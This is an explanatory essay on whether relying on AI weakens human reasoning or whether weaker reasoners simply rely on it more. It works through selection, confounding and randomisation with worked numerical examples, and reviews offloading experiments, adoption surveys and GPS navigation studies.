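# Does relying on AI weaken human reasoning, or do weaker reasoners rely on it more?

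## The causal question and why users differ from non-users

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work that a task requires. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, reviewed what psychologists knew about it and gave the examples of tilting your head to make out a rotated image and programming a phone to remind you of an appointment. Using a shopping list, calculator, search engine or satellite navigation is also offloading. None of this is harmful in itself. Someone who writes down a telephone number frees some attention for other things and loses little by not memorising it.

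People could already hand over storing facts and doing sums, and chatbots now let them hand over arguing, drafting and solving problems too. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, contrast a student who asks a chatbot how to approach a problem, and then still has to solve it, with a student who asks for the complete solution. They call the second request "answer offloading". A student who does this misses the practice, which may have been the only purpose of the exercise.

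The worry is about what people can still do without the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of AI risks for policymakers, says that handing cognitive tasks to AI may weaken people's critical thinking and memory, but that research on this is at an early stage. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar claim about sustained reliance, and *Brainrot* (2026) counts deskilling among the overlooked risks of AI. The South China Morning Post covered the idea in *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026). Plato condemned writing on much the same grounds, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, but few people now think that literacy made anyone less intelligent.

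The question also matters for AI oversight. Somebody has to notice when an AI system is wrong and understand the mistake well enough to correct it. This ability, called oversight capacity, presumably draws on the same reasoning skills that people are handing over to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relays the argument that degraded decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, but calls such society-wide effects highly speculative for now.

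Much of the alarm rests on the observation that people who use AI heavily tend to report, or show, weaker critical thinking than people who use it little. One explanation is causal: their reliance, meaning how much of a task they hand to the tool, has weakened their reasoning. The rival explanation is selection, meaning that heavy users differed from light users before they started using AI and would still differ without it. Perhaps people who find reasoning hard, doubt themselves, or don't much care about the task are more likely to turn to AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) states that studies that measure everyone only once link heavy use to weaker thinking but do not establish that anybody's skill declined.

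The two explanations call for different responses. A school that limits reliance on AI will produce better reasoners if reliance weakens reasoning. But if the whole gap between users and non-users exists because weaker reasoners rely on AI more, the limit will take an aid away from the school's weakest students without improving their reasoning.

### One gap, two parts

A student could spend two years relying heavily on AI, or spend the same two years without relying on it. Either way, she could then take a reasoning test without any tools to measure her unaided performance. Statisticians call her scores in the two scenarios potential outcomes, and the causal effect of reliance on her is the difference between them. She lives only one version of the two years, so nobody will ever see both scores. Cunningham's *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter that traces the idea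 to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, describes this as a peculiar kind of missing data, because the student's other score does not exist and collecting more data will not produce it.

Researchers therefore compare groups, and here the arithmetic is exact. Angrist and Pischke (2009), in *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, write it out for any treatment that people may or may not take. Let Y₁ be a person's score after heavy reliance and Y₀ the score that the same person would get without it. For simplicity, treat light use as no reliance at all. Then:

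observed gap = (average Y₁ of heavy users − average Y₀ of heavy users) + (average Y₀ of heavy users − average Y₀ of light users)

The part before the plus sign is the effect of reliance on the people who rely on AI. The part after it is selection, the difference that would exist even if nobody relied on AI. The equation holds by construction because it just subtracts the average Y₀ of heavy users and adds it back. That average is the only quantity in the equation that nobody observes.

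Suppose heavy users would average 60 on a reasoning test if they had never relied on AI, but relying on it lowers their average by 3 points, to 57. If light users average 70, a survey would find a gap of 13 points. Reliance accounts for 3 of those points and selection for the other 10, so attributing the whole gap to AI would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

The survey cannot reveal that split, because other splits fit it equally well:

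| What is going on | Heavy users without reliance (never observed) | Heavy users, observed | Light users, observed | Effect of reliance | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly selection | 60 | 57 | 70 | −3 | −10 |
| Only selection | 57 | 57 | 70 | 0 | −13 |
| Only an effect | 70 | 57 | 70 | −13 | 0 |
| Reliance helps weak reasoners | 50 | 57 | 70 | +7 | −20 |
| Strong reasoners rely more | 75 | 57 | 70 | −18 | +5 |

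Selection can hide the harm from reliance as well as exaggerate it, as the last row shows. If able, ambitious people are the keenest adopters, selection can hide some or even all of the harm. For example, if heavy users would have scored 73 but lost 3 points to reliance, they score 70, the same as light users, and a survey finds no gap.

A larger survey does not help either, because it measures the gap between groups more precisely without showing how much of the gap is effect and how much is selection. Angrist and Pischke illustrate this with a 2005 American health survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The average was 2.79 among the 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year and 2.07 among the 90,049 who had not. The t-statistic was 58.9, well above the usual threshold of about 2, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.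 It would still be silly to conclude that hospitals make people ill, because sick people are more likely to go to hospital.

A treatment's effect on the people who take it can also differ, even in direction, from its effect on everyone else. Cunningham illustrates this with ten imaginary COVID patients. An all-knowing doctor ventilates only the five who will benefit, which extends their lives by 4.4 years on average. They still live 0.4 years less than the other five because of ordinary selection: if nobody had been ventilated, the gap would have been 4.8 years. But ventilating the other five would have shortened their lives by 3.2 years on average. Similarly, a good estimate of what relying on AI does to people who chose it might be a poor guide to what happens when an employer pushes the rest of the staff to start.

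### Where selection comes from

One source is confounders, which are traits or circumstances that affect both how much a person relies on AI and how well that person performs. For example, a student with two part-time jobs might paste her assignments into a chatbot at midnight and then take the test on four hours' sleep. Her workload increases her reliance and lowers her score, so heavy reliance and low scores would go together even if the chatbot had no effect on her reasoning. Prior ability, motivation and age can also be confounders.

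The usual remedy is to compare people who are alike on the confounders, such as heavy and light users with the same earlier grades. This works for confounders that researchers thought of and measured well. It can also bias the result if researchers measure a trait after AI use has begun. Suppose they match people on confidence in their own reasoning, measured after two years of AI use. If reliance has lowered that confidence, and lower confidence has lowered reasoning scores, then matching on confidence removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

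The other source is reverse causation, in which weak skill leads to reliance rather than the reverse. It needs no third factor. According to the review's key points, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people offload more when a task would otherwise take more mental effort, and their judgments of their own abilities, which can be mistaken, also play a role. A person who is bad at fractions finds them harder than a mathematician does, and so has more reason to offload them.

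Reverse causation and a real effect can operate in the same person. A weak reasoner may rely on AI more, practise reasoning less and become weaker still. The useful question is then how many points each contributes to the gap in reasoning scores between users and non-users.

The order in which AI reliance and poor reasoning appear is weaker evidence of causal direction than it looks. Cunningham tells of a neighbour's rooster that crowed before every sunrise until a feral cat killed it. After that, the sun still rose. A student may start using AI in October because she can already see that the course is getting too hard for her, and her grades may fall in December. The difficulty of the course caused both, even though her reliance on AI came first.

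### What random assignment does

Selection arises because people choose whether to use AI, and random assignment removes at least part of that choice. For example, a study might have 200 people, half of whom would become heavy users and half of whom would barely use the tool. Without relying on it, the first half would score 60 points and the second half 70. If researchers randomly choose 100 people to get the tool, each group will contain about 50 of each sort, because the choice is unrelated to ability. Both groups would then average about 65 without the tool, so selection no longer affects the comparison.

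The people with the tool then use it as they please. Heavy users' scores fall to 57 and light users' stay at 70, so the group averages 63.5, against 65 for the group without the tool. This 1.5-point difference is the effect of access, which trialists call the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone randomly given the tool with everyone who was not, regardless of who used it. It is smaller than 3 points because half of the people with access hardly used the tool. Estimating the 3-point effect among users requires further assumptions. Comparing heavy and light users within the group with the tool certainly fails, even though a coin toss decided who got access. That comparison gives 57 against 70, the original 13-point difference, which again includes all the selection.

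Random assignment removes selection only on average. In any single trial, chance may put 55 weaker reasoners in one group and 45 in the other. With 100 people in each group, such imbalances typically move the gap between groups by about 0.7 points. With ten in each group, the shift is typically more than 2 points, enough to hide an effect of 1.5. The groups must also stay intact after assignment. If researchers drop everyone who does badly during practice, and the tool helps weaker reasoners get through practice, those people will remain in the group with the tool but be removed from the other. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recognised this problem in one of their own experiments and redesigned the next one to avoid it.

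Random assignment sometimes changes a study's conclusion substantially. Angrist and Pischke give the example of hormone replacement therapy for middle-aged women. A large survey of nurses found better health among women who took it, but a later randomised trial found few benefits and serious side effects that the survey data had not revealed. Angrist and Pischke also mention government training schemes for disadvantaged workers, where trainees often earned less afterwards than seemingly similar people who had never enrolled. Selection is a likely explanation, since people enrol in such schemes because they are struggling to find work.

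### Which treatment, and which harm

"AI weakens reasoning" is closer to nine claims than one, because people use "AI" to mean three different treatments and "weakens" to mean three different outcomes.

Access to AI, a single use of it and years of reliance on it are different treatments, and their effects can differ greatly. A school that buys chatbot licences for its pupils changes their access, whether or not they use the tool. A psychologist who has volunteers use a chatbot for 15 minutes changes their use on one occasion. The public worry is mostly about reliance over years. Maier and colleagues suggest that whether AI helps or hinders learning may depend less on its availability than on how learners use it. If so, a school could find no average effect of access while some pupils lose ground by collecting answers and others gain by asking for explanations. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues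 (2026) note in *When AI performs, what remains?* that the evidence mostly covers minutes to weeks, rather than years.

The outcomes are easier to confuse, since all three can appear as the same low score on a test without AI.

- Skill loss is a decline in an ability that a person already had. A doctor who could once read a scan alone, and after years of assistance no longer can, has lost a skill.
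- Failure to form a skill means learning less than one would have learned by practising unaided. Riva and colleagues report the term "never-skilling" for the medical version, in which trainees never acquire the basics. A before-and-after comparison can miss it completely, because a trainee who learned with AI from the start has no earlier peak to fall from, and may even be improving.
- Less effort on the day of the test involves no change in ability. Someone who has just lost a helpful assistant may be annoyed, or may simply not see the point of doing by hand what a machine did a minute ago.

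Each outcome needs different evidence. To show skill loss, researchers need a measurement from before the reliance began and a comparison group to show what would have happened to the skill anyway. To show that a skill failed to form, they need a comparison with people who practised the same material unaided. The choice of comparison matters because a pupil who does her homework with a chatbot may learn less than if she had done it alone, but more than if she had skipped it. Researchers can separate effort from ability by paying participants for correct answers or testing them again on another day.

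Liu and colleagues gave participants a "skip" button, told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, and interpreted skipping as a sign of low motivation rather than low ability. This measure seems sensible, but it may partly reflect ability too, since people who find a problem harder have more reason to skip it.

Researchers can infer little about one pairing of treatment and outcome from evidence about another. For example, people may do worse without AI straight after a single session with it because they are irritated at losing the tool. That irritation may be gone by the next morning, and a thousand such sessions need not add up to any loss of skill. Riva and colleagues similarly point out that when researchers withdraw the assistant and test people immediately, the drop in performance may reflect motivation or adjustment to the changed conditions. Conversely, a short trial that finds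 no harm does not show that years of reliance are safe, because the harm from one afternoon's lost practice may be too small to detect but still accumulate. Evidence that AI does not harm experts' skills also does not show that it is safe for novices. A surgeon with twenty years of experience might keep her skill on very little practice, while her trainee, using the same assistant, never acquires it.

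### The experiment nobody has run

Angrist and Pischke advise anyone with a causal question to imagine the experiment that would answer it if money and ethics were not constraints. They think someone who can't imagine one is unlikely to learn much from survey data.

In an ideal experiment on AI and reasoning, researchers might recruit several thousand people who have never used AI, some of them beginners at a skill and some already good at it. They would test everyone without tools, then randomly assign each person to one of two equal groups. For the next ten years, one group would hand a large, fixed share of the relevant work to an AI system, while the other would do the same work unaided. Supervisors would make sure that both groups complied, and nobody would drop out. Each year, researchers would test everyone without AI and pay well for correct answers, so that people had a reason to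 try. They would repeat the test after some weeks of unaided practice to find out whether any loss lasts. They would also test how well people find planted mistakes in AI output, since spotting an error and doing the task oneself may be different skills.

Researchers could detect a failure to form a skill in the beginners, and skill loss in the experienced people if their performance fell further from its starting level than the unaided group's did. But they could not separate the effect of long reliance from the effect of an early start unless some of the users stopped. Among twenty-year-olds who have used AI continuously, years of reliance equal twenty minus the age at which they began. Angrist and Pischke give a similar example about the age at which children start school. Among children still in school, starting age always equals current age minus time in school, so no experiment can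 separate the effects of the three on their test scores.

Nobody has run this experiment, and money is only one reason. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has yet relied on such a chatbot for ten years. It would be hard to justify assigning children to a decade of chatbot use if researchers suspect lasting harm, or to a decade without it if they expect large benefits. Participants would not keep to the rules either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that people delegate to AI because it is convenient, and that making them work without it runs against their incentives and deprives them of its benefits. Chatbots would also change during the study, so findings in 2036 about the chatbots of 2026 would be mainly of historical interest.

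Researchers can approximate an experiment that randomly assigns AI use and follows people for years, and they can state what their version lacks. Trials that randomly assign access to AI are shorter. Comparisons of students before and after ChatGPT's release can follow people for longer, but they replace random assignment with an assumption. Difference-in-differences, for instance, assumes that two groups of students would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Surveys that measure everyone once have neither random assignment nor a record of change, but they do capture how people ordinarily use AI.

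## Who relies on tools, and why

Selection can explain why heavy users reason worse only if the traits that lead people to rely on a tool are also linked to weaker reasoning. Psychologists have studied the choice to use a tool directly, mostly by giving people a memory task and letting them decide whether to use an aid. People use the aid more when they are bad at the task, but also when they merely believe they are bad at it or want to avoid the effort.

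### Ability, confidence and effort

Gilbert devised a web browser task in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (2014). Ten numbered circles appear in a box, and the participant drags them to the bottom in order. Before each round she gets one or more special instructions, such as to drag circle 3 to the top instead. She can remember the instruction, or she can move circle 3 next to the top edge straight away, so that its position reminds her when its turn comes. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) compares moving the circle early to putting something by the front door so that you don't leave without it.

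Participants set more reminders when they had to remember three instructions instead of one, and when an arithmetic question interrupted them. They also did worse without reminders in those conditions. So the same person offloads more when a task gets harder for them, which must be true if weaker reasoning leads people to rely on tools more.

That experiment could not show whether people used reminders too much. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, put a price on them. Participants earned 10 points for each special circle they got right from memory, but only 1 to 9 points, depending on the round, if they used reminders. Suppose someone gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory earns her 5.5 points per circle on average, so she should turn down reminders at 5 points and accept them at 6. In general:

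break-even offer = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

The researchers measured participants' accuracy with and without reminders in rounds where they could not choose the method. They then compared each person's break-even offer with the offer at which that person actually switched to reminders. On average, people switched too early and earned fewer points than they could have. People with poorer memories also chose reminders more often. A person's tendency to overuse reminders was fairly stable over time, so it looks more like a trait than a passing mood.

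Participants overused reminders partly because they tended to underestimate their own memory, and this underconfidence predicted overuse. When the researchers advised one group which option would probably earn more, the overuse disappeared. But underconfidence was not the only cause. In another experiment, a group made overconfident by easy practice and positive feedback still used too many reminders, as did a group made underconfident by hard practice and negative feedback.

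Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, then trained people to predict their own scores. The training eliminated their underconfidence but not their overuse of reminders, and Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people may also prefer to avoid mental effort. The more recent *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that training can help, so it is still unclear how much of the overuse comes from misjudgment.

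*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) provides more direct evidence that effort affects how much people offload. In the study, 172 people copied patterns under conditions that varied how hard it was to offload. When offloading was harder, people did less of it. They did worse at the copying but remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test.

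Confidence and ability are separate reasons to offload, and they affect the gap between users and non-users differently. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, measured both in 363 people before letting them set reminders. They told one group about the reminder trick and left the other to discover it. Among people with equally good memories, those with less confidence set more reminders. One standard deviation more confidence went with 0.21 standard deviations less reminder use in the group that knew the trick, and 0.38 less in the other. Actual memory performance predicted reminder use only in the group that had to discover the trick, where one standard deviation better performance went with 0.18 standard deviations less reminder use.

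Someone who wrongly doubts a good memory will use a lot of reminders and still do well without them. If most heavy users were like this person, selection would produce hardly any gap in unaided performance between heavy and light users. Self-doubt is a confounder only if it also lowers performance, for instance because people who doubt themselves give up sooner on hard questions. Remembering for a few seconds where to drag a circle is also very different from deciding whether to let a chatbot write an essay, so findings about reminders may not apply to AI use.

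### Taste for thinking, and pressure

Some people enjoy hard thinking and others avoid it when they can. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems". It isn't the same as ability, but people who like thinking presumably do more of it and may get better at it, so need for cognition could be a confounder.

In 2015, Barr, Pennycook and colleagues looked for a link between thinking style and smartphone use in three studies with 660 participants. People with stronger cognitive skills and more willingness to think analytically spent less time using their phone's search engine, according to the University of Waterloo's *Heavy smartphone use linked to lower intelligence*. Use of social media and entertainment apps generally showed no such link, according to the university's *Reliance on smartphones linked to lazy thinking*.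 This counts against the idea that phones dull the mind however they are used. But the same pattern would appear whether searching weakens thinking or weaker thinkers search more. Pennycook called it an open question whether smartphones lower intelligence.

Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, surveyed students at a Chinese university twice, four weeks apart, and matched the answers of 452 of them. The first survey measured need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) and how good it felt to use generative AI. The second measured "problematic use", with statements such as finding it hard to stop using AI when one should be doing something else. Students with a lower need for cognition tended to report more problematic use (r = −0.28), but need for cognition statistically accounts for only about 8% of the variation in problematic use.

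Pressure also seems to matter. Problematic use correlated with academic stress at 0.30. The link between wanting to avoid difficult tasks and problematic use was also stronger among students with high stress (a standardised coefficient of 0.45) than among those with low stress (0.15). The stress scale measured feelings, such as being unable to control important things in one's academic life, so it gives only indirect evidence about workload and deadlines. Still, students who already tend to cut corners plausibly do so more during exam week.

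The four-week gap between this survey's two rounds doesn't settle causal direction, because Kong and colleagues measured problematic use only in the second round, and every student already used AI for academic work at least once a week. Some may have depended on it before the first round, and months of easy answers may have made them enjoy thinking less. The survey supports one half of the selection explanation, that people who dislike effortful thought rely on AI more. All its measures were self-reports and none tested skill, so it provides no evidence on the other half, that these people would reason worse even without AI.

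### Trying a tool and depending on it

Many surveys measure whether people use AI at all, not whether they can manage without it. Such surveys would count both an accountant who tried ChatGPT once and a software developer who turns down work unless she can use AI as users, though only the developer depends on it. Curiosity, money and an employer's permission may determine who adopts a tool, while difficulty and self-doubt may have more to do with who comes to depend on it.

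In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could save time. They ran the survey about a year after ChatGPT's release and linked the answers to official records. About 41% had used ChatGPT for work, but only 16% had used it for a core job task in the past two weeks. A survey that counts all 41% as "users" will mostly measure adoption.

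The adopters were younger and less experienced than their colleagues, yet they had earned slightly more before ChatGPT arrived. Among workers of the same sex, age, experience, wealth and occupation, one who earned twice as much as another was about 6 percentage points more likely to have used it. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign that more able workers adopt it. However, years of schooling and high school grades did not predict use, and grades are probably a better guide to reasoning than pay is. The evidence that early adopters reasoned better than everyone else is therefore weak, but nothing here suggests that they reasoned worse.

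Saving effort explained less of this adoption than one might expect. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task takes, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Telling randomly chosen workers about the time savings did not change how much they used it. Workers said the main obstacles were employers' restrictions and a need for training, neither of which has much to do with how well a person reasons.

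*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 observational studies with a total of 411,430 adults, whose average age was 69 when the studies began. Those who used digital technology were less likely to have cognitive impairment than those who didn't (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52).

The odds ratio of 0.42 compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of non-users have an impairment, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives users odds of 0.105, which means that about 9.5% of them have an impairment. In studies that followed people over time, users also did better, with a hazard ratio of 0.74, meaning that at any given moment their rate of decline was about 26% lower than that of non-users.

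Technology might preserve cognition, a possibility Benge and Scullin consider, but older people also need some cognitive ability to take up a new device and keep using it. *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* (2025) cites research in which processing speed and working memory predicted which older adults adopted technology. Cognitive decline can also make people stop using it. In an American panel study, *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), memory declined faster among people who gave up online shopping. Shopping online may have helped preserve their memory, but they may equally have stopped because their failing memory led to mistakes at the checkout.

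The link remained after adjustment for demographics, socioeconomic status, health and proxies for cognitive reserve (the brain's ability to cope with ageing or damage). That makes differences in wealth or education a less likely explanation. The adjustment can't rule out unmeasured early decline, and Benge and Scullin call for tests of causation in both directions. The meta-analysis also covers digital technology in general, much of which may give people more to think about, so citing it as evidence that handing one's reasoning to a chatbot is safe would be a mistake.

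### How use leads to more use

Once people have used a tool, they are more likely to use it again. Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) gave two groups of people challenging trivia questions, which one group had to answer from memory and the other with Google (Cision, *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*). Everyone then got easier questions and could answer them however they liked. The group that had started with Google used the internet more often for these questions than the other group did (UC Santa Cruz, *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are*, 2016).

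The researchers decided who searched first, so an existing preference for searching cannot easily explain this result. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) describes the same pattern in reminder experiments, where people offload more if an earlier part of the task allowed it. These results don't show that anyone's memory got worse. People may just stick with a method that works, since searching Google usually finds the answer.

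Habit can still make the effect of selection look larger. A small initial difference in how much people rely on AI may grow into a large one without anyone's skill changing, so a widening gap in AI use is not in itself evidence that AI weakens reasoning.

A small model shows how hard it is to detect harm when weak skill also leads to reliance. Let S be a student's skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and R the share of her work that she hands to AI. In each period:

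R = (100 − S) ÷ 100

S in the next period = S − h × R

The first equation makes weaker students rely on AI more. In the second, h is the harm: the number of points a student would lose in one period if she handed over everything. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out learning, forgetting and everything else that happens to students. Here are three students over three periods, first with no harm and then with h = 5:

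| Harm | Student | Skill at start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Reliance after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | Strong | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| h = 0 | Middling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40% |
| h = 0 | Weak | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| h = 5 | Strong | 80 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 23% |
| h = 5 | Middling | 60 | 58.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 46% |
| h = 5 | Weak | 40 | 37.0 | 33.9 | 30.5 | 69% |

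Either way, the students who rely on AI most have the lowest skill. The correlation between reliance and skill is exactly −1 because only skill affects reliance in this model. In real data, workload, confidence and employers' rules would weaken the correlation, but we still couldn't tell from it whether h is zero.

A single survey could produce identical data in both cases. If three other students started with scores of 76.8, 53.7 and 30.5 and suffered no harm, their skill and reliance after three periods would match the last three rows of the table. You could tell the two groups apart only by their starting scores.

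Habit is easy to add to the model. Suppose h is zero and a fifth of each student's reliance in the previous period is added to what it would otherwise be. The weak student goes from handing over 60% of her work to 72% and then 74.4%, while the strong student goes from 20% to 24% and then 24.8%. The difference in reliance grows from 40 to almost 50 percentage points, even though neither student's skill has changed.

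The first equation could also be reversed, so that stronger reasoners rely on the tool more, as they might with a new tool that the ablest people take up first. If R is S ÷ 100 and h stays at 5, the strong student drops from 80 to 68.6 after three periods, and the weak one from 40 to 34.3. A survey would show that the heaviest user reasons best, even though she has lost twice as many points as the lightest user.

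## GPS use and the sense of direction

Drivers relied on GPS for years before people relied on chatbots, so researchers have had time to study the effects of that reliance in several ways. Some surveyed people once, some tested the same people again later, and some ran laboratory experiments in which they chose who would get guidance.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed the drivers to estimate each one's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers then learned two virtual mazes without GPS.

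In one maze, twelve paths lead away from a central platform, with pyramids, mountains and other landmarks in the background. Players see the paths in pairs and have to learn which path in each pair leads to a hidden object. They can learn where that path lies relative to the landmarks, or form a habit, such as going left when they see the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently, without moving the objects. Players who know where the objects are will still find them, but the habit now leads down the wrong path. The drivers each took this test twice, so the second attempt also measured whether they had learned from their mistakes.

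The other maze has eight paths. Drivers collected objects from four of them, then had to find the remaining objects without going down the same paths again. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and described the landmarks they had noticed and used.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers took the tests again. The table shows how GPS use correlated with scores in the full group and with changes in scores among the 13. The ranges are the 95% confidence intervals that Dahmani and Bohbot reported.

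| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours between sessions and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First test with new pairs | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| Second test with new pairs | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| Map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
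| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

The links in the full group are weak. A correlation of −0.22 means that lifetime GPS use statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot had predicted the direction of the effect, so they used one-tailed intervals, which exclude zero more easily than two-sided ones. By the textbook formula, a two-sided interval around even the strongest of these correlations, −0.26, would run from about −0.50 to 0.02. But nine of the 33 correlations between eleven maze measures and three measures of GPS habits were statistically significant, and chance alone would typically produce one or two, so there is probably some link.

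The follow-up improves on a one-time survey because it adjusts for each driver's earlier score and earlier GPS use. The correlation therefore can't arise just because people who were bad at mazes in the first session were still bad at them three years later. Dahmani and Bohbot also stress that the more people had used GPS in the meantime, the more their spatial memory declined.

However, selection can produce a dose relation too. If some people's spatial memory worsens for another reason, and those with greater decline turn to GPS more, then hours of use will rise with decline. The correlations also don't show that anyone got worse, since heavy users may have stayed the same while light users improved at mazes they had seen before. The results are also inconsistent. The second test with new pairs has the strongest correlation in the follow-up and almost none in the full group, while the first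 test has a correlation only in the full group. With 13 people in the follow-up, one or two unusual drivers can cause such differences. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

### Did weak navigators choose GPS?

Dahmani and Bohbot argue against reverse causation. They reasoned that if people used GPS to make up for poor navigation, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction as poor. But drivers' ratings hardly correlated with lifetime GPS hours (r = 0.07) or with how often they relied on GPS in everyday situations (r = −0.01). In the follow-up, GPS use was not significantly related to changes in these ratings either. They concluded that GPS use probably came before the decline.

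The follow-up adds almost nothing to this argument. The correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which covers nearly the whole possible range of −1 to 1.

The result from all 50 drivers is more informative, because its interval of −0.16 to 0.27 makes it unlikely that self-described poor navigators used GPS much more than others. Self-rated sense of direction therefore can't explain much of the link between GPS use and maze scores in this group.

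But the confounder that matters is actual skill, which self-ratings may measure poorly. Suppose skill correlates −0.4 with GPS use and 0.6 with maze scores. Selection would then produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24 between GPS use and maze scores, about as large as the ones in the table, even if GPS did no harm. Suppose also that self-ratings correlate only 0.3 with skill and are related to GPS use only through skill. They would then correlate −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12 with GPS use, which is within Dahmani and Bohbot's interval. So their null result is compatible with selection explaining the whole link.

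Their data suggest the self-ratings were a poor measure. Drivers who rated their sense of direction highly learned the twelve-path maze faster but did worse when the pairs changed (r = −0.25). In the eight-path maze, self-ratings were not significantly related to any score.

Dahmani and Bohbot also report that spatial memory declined in heavy users without a matching decline in self-ratings. If people's spatial memory can get worse without their noticing, steady self-ratings can't rule out that it was already getting worse before they used GPS more.

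People could compensate for a poor sense of direction without recognizing that they have one. Someone who thinks her sense of direction is fine may still start using GPS after getting lost twice in a month. A third factor, such as a dislike of exploring, might also make people use GPS more and leave them with less practice at finding their way.

### Larger surveys

Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 young adults for *How is GPS used?*. People who rated their sense of direction poorly used GPS more for turn-by-turn directions (r = −0.46), a link that was not found in Montreal. Use of GPS for traffic and arrival times was not significantly related to self-ratings (r = −0.18). The turn-by-turn result fits the finding that people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders.

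Topete and colleagues also had 61 people learn the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then point towards buildings they couldn't see and place all eight on a map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (r = −0.34). The correlation with reported use of turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.23), and there was no correlation with use for planning routes or checking traffic. People who navigate badly have good reason to feel they need GPS, so selection could easily produce this pattern. But the intervals around −0.34 and −0.23 overlap heavily, so the two correlations may not differ, and Topete and colleagues say their data can't show whether GPS use weakens navigation, poor navigators use GPS more, or both.

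Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, found a different pattern among 895 drivers with an average age of 71. Frequent GPS users rated their own orientation skills lower, but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that confidence, rather than ability, may determine how much older drivers use GPS.

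This is evidence against a large general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out harm. These drivers probably developed their navigation skills before GPS was common, as Morrissey and colleagues point out, so the survey provides little evidence about people who never had to learn without it. Selection may also have hidden some harm, because men in their late sixties and early seventies were especially likely to use GPS even on familiar routes, and older men tend to do better than older women on navigation tests. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) also found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance.

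In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of an environment (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.08) and at −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction (−0.39 to −0.12). For wayfinding, meaning how well people get to places, the correlation was 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41). Most of the wayfinding experiments measured people while they were using GPS, so that correlation is weak evidence of how well they find their way without it.

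The −0.18 is also hard to interpret because it mixes surveys of people's habits with experiments in which some people used GPS for a single journey. All five correlational studies of environmental knowledge found that people who used or relied on GPS more knew less. Of the six experiments, two found worse knowledge with GPS, two found no difference and two found better knowledge on at least one measure. One of the last two let people keep using GPS during the test. Miola and colleagues judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias, and think causation probably runs both ways.

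### Learning a route

In 2008, Ishikawa and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments. As Dahmani and Bohbot describe it, one group walked six routes with GPS, another used paper maps, and a third walked each route with a researcher before repeating it unaided. At each destination, people pointed back towards the start and drew the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had walked with a researcher.

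That comparison is slightly unfair because the third group had seen each route twice. The map group is a fairer comparison, and the GPS users walked further and stopped more often than they did. But according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers thought unfamiliarity with the technology might partly explain this. The small screen also couldn't always show people's position and destination together. Both problems are probably less serious with a modern phone.

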